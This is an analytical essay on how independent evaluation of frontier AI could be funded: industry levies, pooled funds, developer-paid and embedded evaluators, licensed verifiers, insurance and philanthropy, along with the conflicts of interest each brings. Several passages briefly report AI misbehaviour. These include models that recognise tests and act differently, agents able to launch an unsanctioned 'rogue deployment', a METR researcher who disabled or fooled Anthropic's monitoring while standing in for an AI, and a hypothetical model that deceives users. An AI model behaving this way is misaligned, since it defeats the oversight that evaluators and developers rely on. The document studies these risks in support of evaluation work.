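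The $370 million is an upper bound, because the proposal counts only spending on general-purpose AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and all four companies build data centres for ordinary cloud services. The fund would receive $185 million if half the spending qualified and $37 million if a tenth did. Even $37 million is nearly four times the US centre's ceiling for fiscal 2026. Koivula and Tlaie's estimate has the same problem, because they derived it from companies' capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, which looks like total spending rather than the AI part.

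If contributions were based on spending on frontier AI, someone would have to decide which spending counts. The same chips can train a frontier model and recommend videos, and companies would have a strong incentive to classify the spending as something else. An auditor could check a company's allocation, but the fund would need a rule that is hard to manipulate, such as a fixed share of all data centre spending.

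The base also misses some of the most important developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so a lot of the capital spending behind their models appears in other companies' accounts. Amazon might pay into the fund for a data centre that Anthropic uses, while Anthropic pays little. The fund could fix this by also counting what developers spend on rented computing, but it would then have to avoid charging twice for the same machines.

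Money may not be the main constraint at first, because few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. At $500,000 a year for each specialist, including computing, $370 million would pay for 740 people. A fund of that size would have to spend years training evaluators, or hire them away from the companies and government institutes that now employ them. This shortage suggests starting well below the full rate rather than rejecting the proposal, since steady money would persuade people to enter the field.

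### What companies have given so far

Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund would be voluntary. They wanted the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. The AI Safety Fund's record therefore usefully indicates what voluntary payments are likely to produce.

The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with a little more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, still gave the total as "over $10 million", so the companies do not seem to have added much in two years. A 0.05%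 levy on Amazon's planned 2026 capital spending alone would raise about ten times as much.

The fund has made two rounds of grants. Its managers chose the second group from more than 100 proposals, which suggests that researchers wanted far more money than the fund had. The remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The grants support research, including work on better evaluations, but do not pay for regular assessments of each new model.

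Control of the fund has also moved closer to the companies. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran it until announcing in June 2025 that it was closing. Since then, the fund has been managed directly by the Forum, whose founding members are the companies that contributed. Nothing suggests that this has distorted the grants. But a pooled fund protects evaluators only if its managers are separate from its funders, and here that separation depended on one small organisation staying open. The Health Effects Institute, which carmakers and the US government jointly fund to study air pollution, has run a pool of this kind since 1980.

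Companies also give money to research programmes that governments run. The UK's AISI awarded £27 million to 60 projects across eight countries in the first round of its Alignment Project, which funds research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026). The Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes were also partners. The money goes to outside researchers and doesn't pay for AISI's own tests. But AISI tests the models of companies that help fund its grant programme, so a serious dispute over a test could put that funding at risk.

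### Free riding and withdrawal

Voluntary contributions stay small partly because companies can free ride, a problem that taxation avoids. If a fund catches a dangerous flaw, even companies that paid nothing are spared an accident that might have frightened customers and brought harsh new laws.

Suppose five developers each pay $10 million into a fund, and each gets 60 cents of benefit from every dollar the fund spends. The fund has $50 million, so each developer receives $30 million of benefit, a net gain of $20 million. If one developer stops paying, the fund falls to $40 million. That developer still receives $24 million of benefit and pays nothing, so it is $4 million better off, while the net gain for each of the others falls to $14 million. All five have the same reason to leave, but if they all do, they get nothing.

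The best argument for a compulsory levy is that the companies it covers cannot leave the funding to others. Companies may even prefer a levy, since each can be sure that its rivals are paying too. But a levy applies only to companies within the legislature's jurisdiction. New York, for example, can charge developers whose models operate in the state, but developers elsewhere can read the published safety findings without paying.

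A voluntary fund can reduce free riding by giving members something that outsiders don't get. The German boiler owners' association, for example, inspected and insured its members' boilers. An AI fund could likewise assess only its members' models, and governments or insurers could make an assessment a condition of doing business. Without such a condition, the developers with the most to hide would probably be the last to join.

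The possibility that a company will withdraw can also put pressure on findings. In the 2026 calculation, Amazon would provide about 30% of the Assessment Fund's money, and even Meta would provide about 20%. The fund's managers would know that if they published a damaging report on one of these companies, they might lose a fifth or more of their budget the next year. Pooling weakens each payer's influence much less with only four large payers. Contributors could reduce the risk by signing five-year commitments or paying into a reserve in advance, but someone would have to persuade them.

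Companies that can't opt out of a levy can still lobby to lower it, and they share an interest in doing so. A developer that wouldn't defend a rival's unsafe model may join that rival in arguing that the overseer is too expensive. The history of the NRC's fees shows that legislators listen to such complaints.

A fixed rate creates a subtler conflict of interest. If the fund receives 0.05% of capital spending, its income depends on companies continuing to build data centres. A finding that led them to cancel $20 billion of construction would cost the fund $10 million. The managers' interests would move closer to the industry's without any company threatening them, and they might not notice. The FCA avoids this by setting its budget first and then adjusting its rates to raise that amount. But income then no longer rises automatically as the industry grows, so someone has to argue for every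 increase, as the US centre does now.

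## The case for evaluation paid for by the developer

A developer can hire an evaluator quickly because it needs only a contract, while a levy requires legislation and a pooled fund requires rival companies to agree on a formula. Supporters of developer-paid evaluation think this speed matters a great deal when models improve every few months. New York's levy, by comparison, doesn't start until 2027 and won't necessarily pay for any tests.

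Developers can also pay evaluators enough to compete for the scarce experts who can test a frontier model, many of whom could work for an AI company instead. At $500,000 a year for each specialist, including computing, a team of 20 costs $10 million a year. That is as much as Congress allowed the whole US centre in fiscal 2026, but it is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on training.

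Companies in other industries already pay their own evaluators. Listed companies pay their financial auditors, and manufacturers pay the laboratories that certify their electrical goods. Charging the developer also puts the cost on the company that creates the risk, as a levy does.

### Regulatory markets and private governance

The most developed version of the idea adds a government licence. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, calls it a regulatory market. She set it out in a 2019 paper with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The government sets target outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators whose methods seem likely to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but they can choose which one and switch. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss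 the targets.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, opposes developer-paid evaluation but fairly describes the reasons for it. Legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and rules fixed in advance can't keep up with the technology. Private verifiers work closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods.

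Suppose a law requires developers to run a particular test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Within a year, new models might recognise the test and behave differently during it. Developers would then have to keep running a useless test until an agency changed the rule. A private verifier could replace the test within days, and a verifier that invented a more reliable or cheaper test could use it to win clients.

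Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, argues for a version he calls private governance and compares it to bank supervision. In his 2025 paper, developers can choose whether to join, and those that join get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation that legislators can adapt. The licensed private bodies are known as independent verification organisations (IVOs).

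Hadfield and Ball disagree about whether developers should be required to take part, and the choice affects people harmed by AI. A compulsory system covers even reckless developers, whereas a voluntary one has to offer developers something valuable enough to make them join. If the offer is legal protection, some injured people lose the chance to win compensation.

### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest developer-paid arrangement so far began without any such law. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend), and test their safeguards.

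Embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic says this access lets evaluators watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. They can check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. An evaluator who receives a finished model a week before release can do very little of this.

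Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year, 20 times the US centre's ceiling for fiscal 2026 and about two and a half times the UK AISI's annual budget. This is good evidence that a developer can provide far more money than governments have so far. But the figure doesn't show how much Accenture will earn from evaluating Claude, because it is an investment in capacity rather than a fee. Investors seem to have expected the deal to be profitable, as Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading.

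Accenture was already one of Anthropic's most important customers. In December 2025 the two companies agreed to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, available to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "our largest ever deployment", quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. The companies also set up a joint business group and planned to train around 30,000 professionals. Anthropic said the partnership would develop products for the public sector and for heavily regulated industries such as finance and healthcare.

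Accenture is therefore Anthropic's customer and sales partner as well as its evaluator. It has good reason as a customer to want Claude to be safe, but as a sales partner it could lose business by publishing a finding that frightens its clients. If Faculty's staff discovered that Claude sometimes deceives users, a bank might cancel a project that another part of Accenture was building with Claude.

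Fee dependence doesn't capture this problem, because it leaves out what Accenture earns by helping other companies use Claude. Even a fee of $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, which was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year.

Financial audit has had a similar problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. Accenture has a reputation to protect and may well keep Faculty's evaluators apart from its sales staff, but no law yet requires such a separation for AI evaluators.

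Anthropic is paying for evaluation directly, according to Stanciuc, because the pooled or government money it would prefer isn't available yet. It said that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standards for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. This is a reasonable argument for starting now, but a temporary arrangement risks becoming permanent. After five years and $2 billion, both companies would have a lot to lose from a new system in which someone else chose the evaluator.

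### Who pays OpenAI's assessors

Two months after the Accenture announcement, OpenAI took a different approach. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's four embedded assessors. At least two of them receive no cash from OpenAI for the work.

OpenAI presented the programme as a way to keep its commitments under the White House accord, in which AI companies pledged to use outside evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found this plausible but argued that the programme fell short of a stronger promise from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said in September that outside evaluators would get access like an employee's.

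Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI for the six-week pilot. OpenAI will still give in-kind support by covering the cost of computing and providing devices and temporary workspace. METR, which is funded by donations, doesn't take AI companies' money either.

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Payment |
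|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring to follow | Funded by donations |
| Apollo Research | Places six staff for four months to study whether models try to undermine alignment or control | Unclear |
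| Goodfire | Analyses models' internal workings | Unclear |

Goodfire's role is the closest to ordinary consulting. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the work looked a lot like a contract, and mentioned a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. If OpenAI does pay Goodfire, that would be a normal arrangement for technical help, but readers should then treat Goodfire's public findings as a contractor's.

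Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a more independent job. Apollo's team will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on training meant to stop models from scheming. That experience should make its staff better at the job, but it also gives Apollo a working relationship to protect, whether or not OpenAI pays Apollo.

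Even an unpaid assessor can depend on the developer. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce also expects to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but it and OpenAI haven't settled the details. A harsh report could make OpenAI less willing to agree to it. The prospect of more access may influence a research organisation that wants to study the most advanced models much as the prospect of another fee would. Access also appears to be unequal among the four assessors. NPR reported Sydney Von Arx's complaint that only two of them seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees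 at all.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, made a similar choice when it took no compensation for an audit involving Google DeepMind. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using models from six companies, including Google DeepMind. Asked how to finance auditing on a larger scale, Brundage suggested pooled industry funding.

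These organisations weaken the claim that only a developer can pay for skilled evaluators. But their projects are small, such as a six-week review of one company's tests. Supporters of direct payment have a stronger case when it comes to continuous scrutiny of every frontier developer, which is a much larger task.

### The bills and laws on licensed verifiers

Legislators have begun to turn the IVO model into law. AI Frontiers notes that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers under all three schemes in the table.

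| Scheme | Who selects and pays | Who licenses | What the developer gains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Usually the developer | The state attorney general | Protection from liability for harm | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Connecticut's pilot | Usually the developer | The state consumer-protection department, for up to five IVOs | Help in court, without full protection | Enacted in spring 2026 |
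| Federal FRONTIER Act | The developer | The federal government | Compliance with a legal duty | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |

California's bill, which Fathom backed, would have given developers the most in return for certification. A private organisation accredited by the attorney general would have set safety standards, and developers that met them could have gained protection from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm). If the standards had been too weak, the people harmed would have borne some of the losses.

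Connecticut's law offers companies less protection. Certification will help a company defend itself, but a court could still find it liable, so the company keeps some reason to care whether it deserves the certificate. Because the scheme is a pilot that runs for several years, the state can see how verifiers behave before deciding whether to make it permanent.

The FRONTIER Act, the successor to the Obernolte–Trahan draft, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk. The IVOs would report to federal overseers, so a developer couldn't keep an unwelcome report to itself. This makes the bill closer to Hadfield's regulatory market than to Ball's voluntary scheme. Virginia has been more cautious and has asked a state commission to study the idea.

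### Why verifiers might compete to be lenient

Competition usually improves a service because the buyer suffers if it is bad, but much of the harm from bad safety certification falls on other people. A developer may want the verifier that is least likely to delay its product. Verifiers that need clients will know this and be tempted to be lenient, as credit rating agencies and environmental auditors have been.

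The fee is unlikely to matter much to the developer's choice of verifier. Suppose a one-month delay to a new model costs a developer $200 million, and every verifier charges $5 million. A strict verifier has a 20% chance of causing that delay, and a lenient one has a 5% chance. The developer's expected cost is $45 million with the strict verifier and $15 million with the lenient one. Even if the strict verifier charged nothing, it would still cost the developer $25 million more than the lenient one.

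Liability can reverse this choice. Suppose the strict verifier also lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by half a percentage point, which is worth $50 million on average. A developer liable for the accident should choose the strict verifier, because that exceeds the extra $30 million it costs. A developer with complete legal protection has no such reason. A liability shield therefore encourages developers to join an IVO scheme but makes them less likely to choose a strict IVO.

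The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. If five IVOs shared five large clients equally, each would depend on one client for all its income from this work. Connecticut's verifiers may be able to spread their business among many ordinary companies that use AI, but verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have far fewer possible clients unless they also did other work.

Supporters answer that a verifier might keep one client for a year by approving a dangerous model, but could then lose its licence and with it every client. In Hadfield's design, verifiers compete only over how to meet the outcomes the government requires, and they can't lower those requirements. Verifiers also care about their reputations, since a certificate that nobody trusts is of little use to a developer.

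Judging verifiers by their records works best when failures are frequent and easy to see. If the required outcome were a maximum crash rate for self-driving cars, a government could compare verifiers after a few million miles. It can't do this for catastrophes that have never happened, because a lenient verifier and a strict one could both have perfect records for ten years.

The government would then need its own experts to judge the verifiers' methods. An agency that can't keep up with frontier models will also struggle to tell a good test of those models from a poor one. Charging developers can reduce how much evaluation taxpayers fund, but a credible licensing system still needs a well-funded public body. Capping fees, rotating verifiers or having an outside party assign them could also reduce the pressure on verifiers to be lenient.

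### Mandatory insurance as an alternative

The AI Frontiers essay proposes replacing verifiers with insurers. The law would require AI developers to carry liability insurance. Before selling a policy, an insurer would assess the developer's models and safety practices, then set a premium and perhaps demand extra safeguards. If a model later caused harm that the policy covered, the insurer would pay.

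A developer that bought insurance would still choose and pay the organisation that assesses it, but the insurer would lose its own capital if it underestimated the risk, whereas an IVO that issues a bad certificate may lose only a client or its licence. An insurer could attract customers with lenient assessments and low premiums, but it would lose money when the claims arrived. Safer developers could also expect lower premiums, which would give developers a reason to adopt safeguards that no law requires.

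Steam boiler inspection is an encouraging example, in the United States as well as in Germany. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler company began combining inspection with insurance in 1866. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which designs and habits were dangerous. An insurer of AI systems could probably learn about common failures in the same way, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's data.

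Catastrophes are much harder to price. If five developers each operate for five years without causing one, insurers have 25 developer-years of experience to go on. But if the true chance of a catastrophe were 11% a year for each developer, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The clean record is therefore weak evidence against any risk below about 11%. For a policy that pays out $10 billion after a catastrophe, the expected annual claim is $1.1 billion at a risk of 11% and $10 million at a risk of one in a thousand. An insurer couldn't tell from the record which figure was the better basis for a premium, and the models would have changed over those five years.

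Insurers cover some rare events, such as earthquakes. They set premiums using models of faults and buildings, because waiting for enough earthquakes in one city to rely on past losses would take centuries. AI insurers could similarly use evaluations, near misses and the results of attempts to break safeguards. But the physics behind an earthquake model stays the same from year to year, while a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to turn test results into the probability of a disaster.

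A policy limit also weakens an insurer's incentive to prevent the largest accidents, even if the insurer knows the risks exactly. Suppose the limit is $10 billion and the insurer can ask for one of two safeguards. The first lowers the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The second lowers the annual chance of a $1 trillion accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. Each saves the insurer an average of $10 million a year, because the insurer never pays more than $10 billion. For society, the second is worth $1 billion a year, 100 times as much as the first.

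Raising the limit would help only up to a point, because no insurer can pay more than its capital and reinsurance allow, and a fault in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from business policies. A law requiring cover that nobody would sell would in effect ban frontier development. Some people would welcome a ban, but legislators who want one should choose it openly.

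Nuclear insurance offers a compromise. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of large American reactors buy private insurance, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator must contribute to a shared second layer of roughly $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to these two layers, and Congress would decide how to deal with any remaining cost. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety as well as its own.

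Such a pool could still be far too small. In 2016, Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima nuclear disaster at about ¥21.5 trillion, then around $190 billion, or nearly 12 times the American pool. The worst outcomes that AI evaluators study are larger still, and no payment could compensate for human extinction. Insurers would have good reason to hire strict evaluators for the losses they expect to pay, but someone else would have to fund research on disasters beyond the policy limit.

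## The case for philanthropic funding

Philanthropists already pay for some of the research on disasters too large to insure. A foundation doesn't have to make a profit or win an election, so it can spend money on a danger that may never arrive. It can also move faster than a legislature. The team that became METR, then part of a donor-funded nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, when neither the UK nor the US had a government AI safety institute.

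Donors can also pay for work on questions that no customer wants answered. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that commercial demand supports only a fairly narrow range of evaluations, close to companies' immediate interests. Money from donors worried about safety let evaluators look further ahead and kept them operating in the field's early days.

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that it now cites in its appeal to donors, *Why donate?* Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. The tools of early 2025 made them about 19% slower, but they thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. A company that sells coding tools would have had little reason to pay for that result. The result also didn't suit donors who fear that AI is progressing too quickly, which suggests that they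 weren't choosing METR's conclusions.

Donations also paid for the Frontier Risk Report, METR's pilot with four developers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic and, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. A study like this across four rivals would be hard to run if one of them were paying for it.

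An evaluator funded by donations can also criticise a developer without risking a fee. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR was judging Anthropic's argument rather than estimating the risk, but a paid contractor might have hesitated to publish that conclusion.

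An evaluator funded by philanthropy does not have to ask a minister for next year's budget. METR has a contract with the European AI Office, but describes it as a small part of its income. Founders Pledge argues that the official AI bodies in the US, the UK and the EU are small teams that need to grow quickly. Until they do, philanthropy can pay for some of the work they cannot yet take on.

### Who gives, how much and on what terms

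METR's first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a TED initiative that brings donors together to fund big projects. Its other funders include the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. METR receives small gifts through the donation website every.org in batches and without restrictions, so those donors can't steer its research.

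METR's list of donors gives no amounts. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that covers funding as well as secrets about unreleased models, with six levels of confidentiality from public to "internally siloed". Some donors may have good reasons for privacy, but without amounts, outsiders can't tell how much METR depends on its largest donor. One donor on a list of 20 could provide more than half the money. Epoch AI's *Funders* is more open, giving the date and amount of each donation of $70,000 or more.

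Some of the other amounts are available from Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors brought together by The Audacious Project | METR | $17 million | METR's part of $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND |
| Coefficient Giving | RAND | $10 million | For RAND's work on Canary, over three years from September 2025 |
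| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $22.7 million | General support, October 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $11.9 million | Four grants from March 2025 to July 2026, some for named purposes |
| Jaan Tallinn | SecureBio | $548,000 | General support, from a 2023 grant round |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest grant-maker in the field. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's October grant to Epoch AI was more than twice what Congress allowed the US centre for fiscal 2026. A grant for general support lets Epoch AI choose its own questions, but losing a donor of that size would still hurt it badly.

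METR doesn't list Coefficient Giving as a donor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Coefficient Giving's money still reaches METR, because a programme it funded at the research institute RAND gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects an unspoken understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

The grant text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* only partly supports the theory that Coefficient Giving pays METR through an intermediary. Coefficient Giving gave $10 million for Canary, which aims to develop better ways to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. But the text describes a gift to RAND for RAND's own work and doesn't mention METR, whose $17 million Longterm Wiki traces to The Audacious Project. The gift clearly supports RAND, METR's partner, which probably helps METR. Coefficient Giving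 also supports METR's work indirectly through Epoch AI, which built a benchmark called MirrorCode with METR. METR used such benchmarks to judge what the companies' agents could do.

Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a group of advisers recommends grants. METR thanks the fund for its recommendations, but the size of METR's grant is uncertain. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 in 2025, including matching money, but the site's automatic check found that figure in a grant to SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks. That grant is also relevant because Anthropic uses SecureBio as an evaluator.

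### Donors who own AI shares

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz also took part, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose Schmidt Sciences supports METR. Several of the people who fund AI evaluation have therefore owned part of a company that the evaluators assess. Even if an evaluator takes no money from Anthropic, its donors may profit when Anthropic does well.

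Moskovitz's holding has attracted the most attention. The New York Times covered it on the day Anthropic listed its shares, in an article that Jacobine (2026) reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling it. The Times said the stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Moskovitz had also been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board.

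The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check who decides when to sell the shares, or whether the same people approve grants to evaluators. They also can't tell from this account whether Good Ventures holds the stake. The transfer removes the couple's personal profit, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic's share price rises.

Bass (2026), a critic who used X to call for a congressional investigation, says the nonprofit is Good Ventures. Bass also says the stake was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and made up most of the foundation's portfolio. The couple's spokesman confirmed neither the name nor the figures. The figures are at least plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, so $500 million would have been about 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would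 be worth about $12 billion at the company's $1.5 trillion listing valuation, though later share issues would have diluted the original stake.

METR takes no money from Anthropic and doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving as a donor, so on the public evidence Bass is wrong to conclude that it is "on Anthropic's payroll". The remaining argument is that METR won't criticise Anthropic harshly because a fall in the value of Anthropic's shares would leave less money for safety organisations.

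A rough calculation suggests that this incentive is small for any one report. Suppose a foundation holds $7 billion of Anthropic shares and a damaging evaluation lowers their price by 10%. The foundation loses $700 million. If it gives away 5% of its assets a year, roughly the minimum for a US private foundation, it has $35 million less for grants each year. An evaluator that receives 1% of those grants would lose $350,000 a year. A frightening result might also persuade other donors to give more.

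An evaluator would have more reason to fear offending a donor who can cancel a whole grant. But Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. An evaluator trying to please him would probably not hide Anthropic's faults.

The larger danger is that many safety organisations could lose money at once. Having many donors offers less protection than it seems to if several of them hold the same shares. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 already wiped out one fortune that had funded the field.

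### Gifts from AI company staff

Anthropic's employees could soon become much bigger donors. About half of them pledge shares to charity through a matching programme, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the company's match at about $53 billion, at a share price of $95.

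Little of this money can be donated yet, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some shares will go into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose holders recommend where the money goes. US law doesn't require these funds to pay out a minimum amount each year.

Most of the gifts may go to causes unrelated to AI. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes charities preparing to seek money for work ranging from global health to animal welfare. But 0.1% of the pledges and match would be $76 million, more than four times METR's grant through The Audacious Project. Any evaluator that accepted such gifts could quickly come to depend on people whose fortunes are mostly in Anthropic shares.

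METR now refuses gifts from AI company employees. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to them if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule excludes some of the potential donors who best understand METR's work, just as they are about to become very rich.

The new rule clearly covers an employee who tells a donor-advised fund to pay METR. It is less clear whether it covers an employee who gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR, and METR accepts money from pooled funds. Its literal wording also doesn't cover someone who has left Anthropic but kept the shares. METR may well refuse such gifts in practice, but it could easily state this explicitly.

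Anthropic's founders and the company itself have even more to give. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but Canelakes notes that these pledges are revocable and not legally binding. The company has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so a grant from it to an evaluator would still be developer money, even if it were described as charitable. METR's policy of refusing company funding should rule out such a grant, but other evaluators may not have a similar policy.

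### Shared donors and shared staff

Much of the criticism concerns people as well as money. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good with their money and careers. Their donations helped build the evaluation field, and people from the movement now work at AI companies, foundations and evaluation organizations.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps these connections among the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind a recent letter on embedded evaluation. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded charities that then set up the organisations inspecting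 those companies.

The comparison raises a fair question about public trust, but it doesn't show that a finding was wrong. Bak-Coleman says the argument is about the structure of the field and whether the public can accept the field as independent, and does not depend on anyone's intentions. Selling shares or moving them into a charity therefore wouldn't fully answer the argument.

Gyges attacks METR more directly. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees also used to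 work at Coefficient Giving.

A former chief executive no longer decides on grants, so this is weaker evidence than a current financial tie. Friendships may still matter, because it is harder to accuse a friend of carelessness than a stranger. Gyges also points out that METR has only about 35 employees, while ABC News reports that Anthropic has 5,300. With so few staff by comparison, even completely independent evaluators would miss a lot.

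Political opponents have used the same connections. Curi reported in September 2026 that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. That timing addresses the concern about the investigation, but METR now has assessors inside OpenAI, so the marriage is still relevant when METR decides who should work on those assessments.

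The critics suspect different biases. Evaluators would be too kind to Anthropic if donors' shares were the main influence, but too alarmed about AI in general if effective altruism were. Bass combines the two by arguing that frightening reports make Anthropic's models seem powerful and encourage regulation that favours the company. This is possible, but the theory is very hard to test because reassuring and alarming reports would both count as evidence for it.

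Leicht identifies a more concrete conflict, which is that some donors who fund evaluators also fund policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. If the groups succeed, the evaluators gain work and influence. Leicht warns that opponents will exploit these connections, and suggests that evaluators become ordinary businesses with less attachment to a cause, while governments and civil society decide which tests to order. That would separate campaigning from testing, but the evaluators would then need paying customers, and donors stepped in because the commercial market is narrow.

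AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and people who have worked at frontier companies are well placed to test frontier models. This is a good reason to hire them, but it doesn't settle how long they should wait before assessing a former employer or what they should disclose.

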